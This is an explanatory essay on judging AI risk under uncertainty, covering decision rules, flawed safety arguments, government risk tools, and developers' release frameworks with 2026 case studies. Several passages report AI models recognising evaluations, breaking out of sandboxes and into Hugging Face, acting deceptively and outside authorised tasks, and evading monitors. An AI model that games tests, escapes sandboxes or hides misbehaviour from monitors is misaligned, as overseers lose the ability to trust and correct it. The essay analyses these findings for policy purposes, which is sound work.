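Testing may also fail to reveal the risk, because a model that can distinguish a test from real deployment could behave well in every test and still sabotage real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company, looking for attempts to sabotage safety research. It also examined whether models could tell such an evaluation from real deployment.

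AI models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model follows its intended goals, in 96 per cent of test cases.

If a model behaved differently whenever it suspected it was being tested, only 400 of the 10,000 clean tests would be evidence of how it behaves otherwise. The upper limit on its failure rate would rise from 0.03 to 0.75 per cent, or up to 7,500 failures a day at a million daily uses. The limit could be higher still, since a model might suspect a test without writing it down.

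A model that considers whether it is being tested may still act as it would otherwise, so the 96 per cent figure does not show that the results are wrong. But more tests of the same kind can't show whether they are. Evaluators need either tests that the model cannot tell from real work or evidence from real work.

### Choosing without probabilities

Maximin, which compares only worst cases, does not require probabilities. *Minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, does not require them either. An option's regret is how much worse its result is than the best result available in the same circumstances, and the decision-maker chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

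The table applies both of them to the benefits agency's original figures, assuming that a pilot would reveal any fault and that the harm is irreversible. It shows how many wrongful refusals each option avoids over five years, compared with leaving every claim to officials.

| | No fault | Fault | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully now | 5,000 | −9,000 | −9,000 | 9,000 |
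| Pilot first | 4,100 | −900 | −900 | 900 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |

An agency following maximin would withhold the system, because results could then be no worse than they are today. An agency following minimax regret would choose the pilot. If the system is sound, withholding it would fail to prevent 5,000 wrongful refusals, whereas the pilot would result in at most 900 more wrongful refusals than the best option, whether or not the system is sound.

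Maximin would still reject the pilot if a fault caused one extra wrongful refusal instead of 900. It gives no weight to the 4,100 wrongful refusals that a sound system would avoid, so it suits only decisions where the possible gains hardly matter. The pilot is worthwhile on average until the chance of a fault reaches 82 per cent. An official who withholds it is acting as if the chance were higher than that, and colleagues can ask whether anyone believes it is.

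Minimax regret leads to a more sensible choice here, but the choice depends on which possibilities the agency lists. Suppose someone adds the possibility of a fault that the pilot misses. In that case, the pilot would lead to 9,900 extra wrongful refusals, full deployment to 9,000, and withholding to none. The largest regrets become 9,900 for the pilot, 9,000 for full deployment and 5,000 for withholding, so the rule now favours withholding the system. Because the rule ignores probabilities, the result is the same whether the pilot would miss half of all faults or one in a million, which gives whoever writes the list a great deal of influence over the decision.

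A decision-maker who applies a *safety margin* still uses the estimate of risk, but sets a stricter threshold than the break-even point. Engineers similarly design a bridge to carry more than the heaviest load they expect. The agency's break-even chance of a fault is 10 per cent, so with a twofold margin it would deploy fully only if its estimate were below 5 per cent.

A safety margin protects against moderate errors in the risk estimate, and it can help with some surprises. An extra-strong bridge will hold a crowd that nobody predicted, but it may collapse if a ship hits one of its supports. The size of the margin is a matter of judgement, and a large enough margin amounts to a ban on deployment.

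### When the worst outcomes dominate the average

Estimates of expected harm can also become unreliable when nobody knows how quickly the chance of a disaster falls with its size. The table compares two hypothetical technologies, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 people. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes an accident 100 times less likely with the first technology but only five times less likely with the second, which has what statisticians call a *heavy tail*.

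| Deaths | Yearly chance, thin tail | Expected deaths | Yearly chance, heavy tail | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.2% | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01 | 0.04% | 4 |
| 100,000 | 0.000001% | 0.001 | 0.008% | 8 |

With the thin tail, an analyst who stops after the first row misses only a tenth of the total, but with the heavy tail each row adds twice as much as the one before, so the total depends mostly on where the analyst stops. Past accidents are little help in telling the two technologies apart, because even with the heavy tail there is about a 95 per cent chance of going 20 years without an accident that kills more than 100 people.

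The economist Martin Weitzman applied this reasoning to climate change in 2009. Scientists have to infer from limited data how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, so extreme warming has a small probability that falls only slowly as the warming gets more severe. Weitzman also assumed that losses grow without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. Under his "dismal theorem", these two conditions make the expected loss infinite, so society should be willing to give up almost anything to avoid it.

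William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only in the special case where the tail is sufficiently heavy and the loss has no limit. The same assumptions would also justify unlimited spending on tiny risks, such as an asteroid strike. Robert Pindyck showed that once the loss has a ceiling, a heavy tail need not justify more spending than a thin one. He also pointed out that society faces several possible catastrophes and cannot spend most of its income on each. Weitzman accepted that some ceiling must exist, but the answer then depends heavily on where the analyst sets it.

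The critics are right that an infinite answer cannot guide a budget, but the warning about averages still holds. Deaths from AI cannot exceed the number of people alive, yet the worst case can account for most of the expected deaths. In the forecasts behind the claim that AI is 4,000 times too dangerous, about two-thirds of the expected deaths came from a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction. An assessor can show this by reporting expected harm with and without the worst outcome.

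### Errors in the risk analysis itself

A very low estimate of risk may be less certain than it looks, because the analysis behind it could be wrong. Ord and colleagues point out that an expert's figure is really the probability of disaster if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. If the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening when the argument is flawed, that possibility alone adds one in a million to the overall risk. The best estimate is then about 1,000 times the report's figure.

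Calculating a smaller probability of harm barely lowers the overall estimate of risk if the calculation is just as likely to be wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. With the same chances of error as in the original calculation, the overall estimate would still be about one in a million.

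The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that scientists would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never need retracting. The error can be in the calculation, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. It can also be in the model, as at Castle Bravo, or in the underlying theory, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it.

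Ord and colleagues test their argument on particle colliders, which some people feared might turn the Earth into "strange matter" or create a black hole. One safety study put the risk of a collider in Brookhaven, New York, turning the Earth into strange matter below two in a billion a year. The study's argument had about 30 steps. If each step had just a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, far larger than the risk the study estimated.

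Reviewers found errors in this work. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how another team, led by Busza, put the risk below one in 5,000 under one set of assumptions and called this "a comfortable margin of error". After the physicist Adrian Kent criticised the analysis, the team changed the figure to one in 50,000 and stopped judging what level of risk was acceptable. Five years after the Brookhaven collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than physicists had assumed, since nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate was still below one in a trillion a year, but experts had relied on the argument without noticing the flaw.

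When a risk estimate is moderate, such as the agency's 20 per cent, an error could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. An estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so an error can matter only if the true risk is higher. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid every action that cannot be proved safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. That changes only if there is a plausible way for one action to do more harm than the other.

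Another serious weakness of the method is that nobody knows what to enter for the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit this. For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, they calculated that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it bold to assume this without an argument. A physicist could reply that any particular figure above 0.15 per cent is just as arbitrary. The calculation is more useful for exposing false confidence than for producing a new estimate.

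AI developers make arguments with the same structure. Suppose a company estimates a one-in-a-million chance that its model will help cause a disaster, because the model could not pass any test of dangerous knowledge. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the tests missed what the model can do, and a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster in that case, the risk is about one in 20,000, or about 50 times the company's estimate.

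The best protection against a flawed safety argument is to have several independent ones. CERN's safety report on the Large Hadron Collider argued that any small black holes it created should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which is unlikely under current physics. If they did lose it, cosmic rays would already have created similar black holes that destroyed dense stars, which astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each have a one-in-100 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million. Three arguments that an AI model is safe offer much less protection if they all rely on the same test scores.

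### How official tools treat an unknown answer

When officials don't know the answer to a question on a government risk questionnaire, the rule for scoring it affects whether they try to find out. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option, so investigating a question about risk can only raise the score. Suppose a department has 80 risk points out of 169, or 47 per cent, and has not investigated questions worth another 10. It stays in Level II. If it investigated and the answers were the worst possible, it would have 90 points, or 53 per cent, and would move to Level III, where an official must make the final decision.

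The instruction has the opposite effect for safeguards, where a low score reduces the department's credit. A department that doesn't know whether its software keeps a proper audit trail gets fewer mitigation points and could lose its 15 per cent deduction. Read literally, the Canadian rule rewards departments for learning about their safeguards but not about their dangers. Publishing the result, repeating the assessment before launch and having to provide evidence on request all limit the problem, although it is hard to ask for evidence of something that nobody has studied.

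The Australian Government tells officials to choose the higher risk rating when they are uncertain or disagree. This gives an agency that believes its system is safe a reason to gather evidence, because good results can lower the rating. It also means that an agency that suspects its system is unsafe can't avoid the higher rating by choosing not to investigate.

This incentive can disappear because the overall rating is the highest of the eight ratings. If an agency has already rated privacy as high-risk, spending money to show that discrimination is a medium risk, not a high one, won't change the overall rating. The rule for uncertain cases could also encourage officials to sound certain, because someone who is unsure whether a risk is low or medium must choose medium, while a more confident colleague with the same evidence can choose low.

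The European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) asks model developers that sign it to include a safety margin when they decide whether a severe, large-scale risk is acceptable. The margin must account for uncertainty about the model, the assessment and the safeguards. For example, a model may become more capable after testing, evaluators may fail to draw out its full ability, and users may get around its protections.

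Suppose a company thinks a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 on some test, but its measurements could be wrong by 10 points. It should add stronger safeguards once the model scores 50. If better testing cuts the possible error to 5 points, it can wait until 55. Each reduction in error lets the company wait longer, and if it learns that a test is less accurate than expected, it should add the safeguards at a lower score. In principle, this is the best incentive of the three, but the code doesn't set the size of the margin, so the company chooses it. A company that claims a possible error of 2 points without checking could wait until 58, so an outsider has to test the claimed margin as well as the score.

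### Resilience in place of prediction

Some researchers think governments should rely less on predicting AI risks. *A Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers* (2026), which three researchers developed with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, recommends making society more resilient. This involves making people and institutions less vulnerable, stopping harm from spreading, and staying able to adapt as knowledge improves (described in Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*).

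Régis and colleagues give the example of cyberattacks, where researchers may know that AI can help with certain steps without being able to estimate how much more often attacks will happen or how much more damage they will do. If governments wait for conclusive data, it may arrive too late. Meanwhile, the share of firms in OECD countries that use AI rose from 8.7 per cent in 2023 to 20.2 per cent in 2025, so waiting for evidence has not kept the technology out of use.

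The benefits agency could apply the guide's advice without knowing what kind of fault its software has. It could make temporary payments to people who appeal, so that they do not immediately lose their home after a wrongful refusal. It could limit how many claims one version of the software decides in a week, to stop a fault from spreading. It could also keep enough trained officials to take over. These measures would help with a fault in the software, a cyberattack or an ordinary mistake by an official.

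Resilience measures remove the need to predict a particular fault, but they cost money, so somebody still has to judge how much protection to buy. Suppose 20,000 people appeal each year and the agency pays each of them £1,200 while they wait, at a total cost of £24 million. If 3,000 of them were wrongly refused, £3.6 million goes to those people and the rest to people who did not qualify. Whether the payments are worthwhile depends on how many wrongful refusals the agency expects and how many evictions the payments would prevent.

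Adapting also depends on noticing that something is wrong. Developers commonly use a second AI system to read an AI agent's actions and reasoning and stop the agent before it does harm. The AI Security Institute found that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. A government that relies on correcting problems quickly therefore needs to protect its ability to detect them, for instance by refusing to use agents whose work nobody can check.

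*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, argues more broadly that risk management suits older, precisely specified software but not generative AI. The paper's reason is that generative AI adapts continuously, produces endlessly varied output and interacts with complicated human systems. That goes too far as a general rule. The benefits agency can count wrongful refusals whether or not its software is generative, and many uses of generative AI have measurable outcomes. The argument is stronger for effects on society as a whole, such as how people will learn or vote once most of them use AI every day, because there is no obvious event to count.

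### When fear of the unknown blocks a useful system

The UK Government, by contrast, worries that fear of unknown risks will stop people from adopting useful technology. Its AI toolkit recommends managing risks throughout a system's life instead of trying to settle them all before launch.

The toolkit gives no figures on how many useful systems this fear has blocked, but the reasoning can be tested on the benefits agency. An official who says the software might do some harm nobody has imagined could say the same about keeping the current process, since officials might retire in large numbers or a hidden bias in their training might come to light. As with the pencil, an unspecified danger is a reason to reject the software only if it is more likely with the software than without it.

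Unknown risks are sometimes a good reason for caution. Software that decides claims repeats the same mistake on every claim, whereas 500 officials make different mistakes, so an unknown fault in the software could do more damage before anyone notices. That specific concern supports precautions such as limiting how many claims the software decides at first. A tool that sorts letters by date has no comparable way to cause a disaster, so "unknown risks" alone would be a poor reason to reject it.

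The UK Government's experience with Assist, a generative AI tool for its communications staff, shows that an organisation can start using AI before it knows all the risks. *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), which the government published to help other teams find and track unintended consequences, describes the tool. The Assist team began a pilot in November 2023, and Assist later became the first such tool approved for use across the government. The government says the tool has saved thousands of hours of work. But communications staff can correct a bad draft before anyone else sees it, while a claimant wrongly refused by software has no such protection unless the agency provides it.

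For systems like these, the Mila guide and the UK toolkit lead to similar decisions: the agency should start small, watch for problems and be able to withdraw the system. Both approaches depend on people being able to learn from the first serious failure. If a system could help someone start a pandemic, monitoring after release could not undo the deaths in the first outbreak. Before release, the developer would need strong evidence of safety or a reason to think that the gain justified the risk.

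## How AI developers decide whether to release a model

Companies that build the most advanced models judge the evidence of safety themselves, under their own rules. The current rules are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Each company lists abilities that would make a model dangerous and tests new models for them. If a model has or might have one of these abilities, the company strengthens its safeguards.

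At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends whether to release the model. The company's leaders then decide, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. At Google DeepMind, an internal body must approve a written safety argument before a broad release, according to a summary by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas.

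### Abilities in place of probabilities

The table simplifies the capability thresholds that OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the "High" level, and also requires them during development for a model at the "Critical" level.

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021 | Gives significant help to people with a basic technical background |
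| New biological or chemical weapons | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one without human help | Replaces the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need |
| Hacking | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | No threshold |
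| Faster AI research | High: equals giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: achieves a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Could replace all research staff at a competitive cost, or doubles the rate of AI progress |
| Sabotage by the AI itself | No threshold, but under study | Could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |

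Before release, a developer can test how much a model would help an attacker, but not how many people would try to misuse it. OpenAI therefore bases its threshold on how much the model helps, and requires safeguards for any model that crosses that threshold. This lets the company act before anyone gets hurt. But because OpenAI doesn't estimate the number of potential attackers, the threshold is the same whether ten people would misuse the model or 10,000.

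OpenAI considers likelihood again when it judges its safeguards. It has to be confident that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it sets no probability threshold for this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, mentions estimates of the probability and severity of harm, but its risk tiers describe only what a model can do.

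Two companies can also reach different conclusions from the same facts. If automation tripled the speed of AI progress, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold, but OpenAI would still be short of the fivefold speed-up it counts as Critical. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. Crossing the threshold triggers extra duties, such as an outside review if Anthropic publishes its risk report with important parts removed, but does not oblige the company to stop.

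### Which harms count

OpenAI tracks an ability most closely only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path to the harm, and the company must be able to measure the ability. The harm must also be:

- *severe*, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
- *net new*, which means that people could not already cause it on that scale and at that cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021
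- *instantaneous or irremediable*, which means that people feel it immediately or that no feasible measure could put it right.

The last criterion gives reversibility an unusually prominent place, but the "or" weakens it, since a sudden harm qualifies even if people could repair it later. Harm that builds up slowly is harder to fit under the criterion, as when a model slightly misleads millions of people every day. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, saying it did not fit the criteria, and now handles it through usage rules and monitoring.

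The requirement to measure the ability is practical, because a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model crosses it. However, being hard to measure does not make a danger less likely. OpenAI puts some of these dangers in a separate research list, including a model's ability to deliberately underperform in safety tests.

The framework also ignores harms that matter a great deal to the people who use a model. It would not count a hidden fault as severe even if the fault led the fictional benefits agency to wrongly refuse 13,000 claimants. A supplier could truthfully say that its model had passed every test in the framework, and the agency would still not know about the fault.

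Anthropic describes catastrophic risks as risks of the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. It gives no number for severity, but for new biological and chemical weapons it has in mind events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic.

### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a much lower threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI uses the same figures in its legal framework but mentions only deaths, not serious injuries.

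OpenAI works with two definitions of serious harm, one from Californian law and one of its own. An accident that killed 500 people would be catastrophic under the law but too small to count as severe under the company's definition. Neither definition gives a probability above which the risk becomes unacceptable.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a rule for when developers must stop. Developers that sign it must define measurable tiers of risk, decide whether each large-scale risk is acceptable, and explain how they decided. They may go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise they have to add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. But each developer writes its own criteria and applies them to its own model.

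To comply, OpenAI adds a safety margin and has treated some models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. If it accepts a risk because nobody has found a reliable way around its filters, for example, everyone involved knows to revisit the decision once somebody does.

### Whether benefits can justify a risk

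Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain in its regular risk reports whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and if so, why. Most of the government tools leave out this step, and OpenAI has no equivalent. OpenAI's safeguards must be good enough however useful the model is, although its Safety Advisory Group tries to recommend measures that disrupt the company's work as little as possible.

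OpenAI's rule protects against exaggerated claims of benefit, but it holds a model that could speed up medical research to the same standard as one that writes better advertisements. Anthropic's rule can distinguish between them, but it contains no scale for benefits, and the company that earns money from a release decides how much good the release will do.

### The argument from rivals

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, the company replaced that policy with one that separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It no longer commits to following the industry recommendations unless other companies do too.

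Anthropic explains this as a collective action problem. If one careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Withholding a model prevents only the attacks that would have happened before a rival released a comparable one, because criminals can then use the rival's model instead. The delay can still be valuable if people use it to repair vulnerable software or prepare for an outbreak.

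But a rival's model replaces benefits as well as harms. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that another company will release an equivalent model next week. Withholding the first model then prevents only about a tenth of the expected harm, but it also costs the public only about a tenth of the expected benefit, because people can use the other one. The break-even inequality becomes

0.1 × B > 0.1 × p × H

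If a rival would release a similar model anyway, the harm from releasing and the cost of not deploying shrink by the same factor, so a model that was too dangerous to release still is. The developer does lose revenue and influence if it holds back, and a rival's release doesn't make up for those losses. Anthropic would say that its influence makes AI safer. That may be true, but if the company uses this to justify a release, it needs evidence for it.

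The calculation also changes if the rival has weaker safeguards. Releasing the safer model could attract ordinary users who would otherwise have used the rival. It would do little about deliberate attackers, who can still choose whichever model refuses the fewest of their requests.

### How small increases add up

The companies measure marginal risk against different baselines. OpenAI's threshold for known biological and chemical weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021. When Anthropic assesses help with new weapons, its baseline is a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023.

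Measuring against fixed dates like these shows a gradual build-up of risk that comparisons with current rivals can hide. Suppose a novice with 2021 tools has a one-in-1,000 chance of making a weapon, a rival's model raises it to four in 1,000, and a new model raises it to five. The new model makes success five times as likely as in 2021 but only 25 per cent more likely than with the rival's model. If ten releases in a row each raised the chance by 25 per cent, it would end up about nine times as high (1.25¹⁰), but no company would have reported an increase of more than 25 per cent.

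Even so, OpenAI considers rivals later on, when its Safety Advisory Group takes other companies' models into account in judging whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI may also relax its own safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It has to confirm rigorously that this has happened, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions do constrain OpenAI, but the last one ties its minimum safeguards to the behaviour of a less careful company. The condition on overall risk would also be easy to meet after a reckless release, because almost anything OpenAI did would then add little to it.

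Comparing each model with the others can also leave no developer responsible for most of the risk. Suppose a terrorist group needs only one suitable model to cause a catastrophe, and the yearly chance of one is zero with no models available, 1 per cent with one, 1.1 per cent with two and 1.2 per cent with three. The chance rises with each extra model because the group has another set of safeguards to try to break. Three developers can each correctly report that withdrawing their own model would lower the risk by only 0.1 percentage points. Their reports add up to 0.3 points, a quarter of the 1.2 points that withdrawing all three models would remove.

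Anthropic tries to limit this problem by reporting the absolute level of risk, even when its own contribution is small. If a decision relies heavily on an argument about marginal risk, the risk report must be approved by both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can choose directors. Anthropic must also disclose how it tried to warn the public and encourage regulation.

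The company also makes some promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until the lead is gone, whichever comes first. If every competitor near that level has strong safety measures, the company will match them or delay. Both promises apply only when there is strong evidence about work that other companies keep secret, so they may rarely take effect.

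A rule that bound every developer would address the problem directly, because no developer could then expect a rival to release what it had withheld. Both companies say they want something like this. Anthropic thinks third parties should judge developers' safety arguments, preferably by similar standards in different countries. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would push for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

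### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public, citing a large increase in its hacking ability. The company feared that attackers would use the model to break into software. Defenders could use the same ability to find and fix weaknesses first, so Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing.

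Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, while attackers also have to exploit them, so the public evidence was stronger for the feared harm than for the benefit.

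If other developers kept to the trend, the restriction could have given defenders a head start of about seven months. Two months into that period, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for everyone. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026).

This small release resembles the benefits agency's pilot. It brought some of the benefit early and gave Anthropic time to build safeguards, but everyone else had to wait two months. It also suggests that Anthropic considers more than its published thresholds, since its policy has no threshold for hacking.

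### GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a different model, Astra, and confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen material from the test in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During the new test, Astra discovered and used two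 flaws that nobody had reported.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards of a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes only a partial halt. The company paused some training for two weeks and its largest planned training run for longer, restarting that run on 28 August. Smaller runs continued under stricter controls. OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical on the same day it announced that the model's safeguards were sufficient, so outsiders cannot identify a period when the rule clearly stopped the project.

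OpenAI said in the same August announcement that it would change its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, as Constantin notes. By late September, it wanted structured safety documents before any advanced training run of this kind continued, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

The evidence for Astra's safeguards was mixed. When testers tried to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, it refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would get through at least once about 59 per cent of the time, though in practice attempts are not independent. OpenAI also has other safeguards, including filters and stricter treatment of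 suspicious accounts.

OpenAI also tested whether the model itself would misbehave. It gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to break in during 56 per cent of the tests and Astra during none.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by Sol, and that Astra's written reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information. Astra could have misbehaved less, or the monitors could have missed more of its misbehaviour. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitors caught 80. They would catch Astra 40 times if it misbehaved 50 times and they caught the same share, but also if it misbehaved 100 times and they caught only 40 per cent. The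 count of flags alone is therefore not evidence that Astra behaved better. The tests that gave the models a chance to break in do suggest real improvement, because OpenAI could observe what the models did there.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September but at first limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate work to protect software. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

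### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI decided against releasing the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to do more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). The company confirmed on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, said tests had found more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

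The decision seems to have depended on how the model behaved, not on what it could do. OpenAI had already released a model with Critical hacking ability, so crossing that threshold no longer ruled out a release. But part of OpenAI's case for safety was that Astra stayed within its limits, and a successor that did so less reliably would have weakened that case. The successor's expected benefit was that it would need less human help, which would have made the problem worse because people would also have paid it less attention.

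The public probably lost little. People could still use GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so they missed only the improvement from one version to the next for a few weeks.

Giving up the planned launch of GPT-6.1 is more convincing evidence of OpenAI's priorities than a promise would have been. But if the company already expected to have GPT-6.2 ready within weeks, it may have given up less than it appeared to. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

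The decision shows that poor results in alignment tests can stop a release, but not that GPT-6.1 would have done any harm. The model might have caused a disaster, or only minor problems for a few programmers by changing their files without permission. Nobody outside the company used it, so there will be no record of incidents to check.

### Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5.2 and rated its risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. The concern was that the model might act against its instructions while people relied on it for important work. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) describes the evidence. It also reports that the model is better at finding bugs, which is the benefit defenders wanted from Mythos Preview.

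Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed-off environment for running software. The model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, a model already in use, and 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5.

The comparison with Opus 5.5 suggests that the new model adds little risk of this kind. The fall from 39 per cent is harder to interpret, because Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. It may behave better than Mythos 5, or it may have recognised more of the tests, or both. Anthropic said that this suspicion makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

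"Low" therefore describes Anthropic's best judgement, and the uncertainty around it is wider than the word suggests. The rating also gives no probability.

Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

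### Who holds the evidence

In all these cases, the developer chose most of the tests, ran them and decided which results to publish. Its explanation can show which considerations it took seriously, particularly when the decision meant giving something up. An outsider can check the reasoning but usually not the results, and cannot know which other tests the developer ran.

The outside analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company's rules for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Google DeepMind involves outside parties "where required or appropriate", so the choice is mostly left to the company.

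Anthropic has more detailed rules for reviewing its risk reports. An outside reviewer must not have a financial interest in the company, and should not depend on Anthropic and similar companies for its success. The reviewer receives an almost complete version of the report and can publish its disagreements. At least 200 employees also see the full version, so many people inside the company could criticize a misleading public report. However, the policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one.

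METR, an independent evaluator, had such access to Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used the company's internal data to estimate how much faster its models were improving. METR separately concluded that Anthropic's own risk report from August had understated the acceleration. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's account of that evidence, and on Anthropic's word for the rest.
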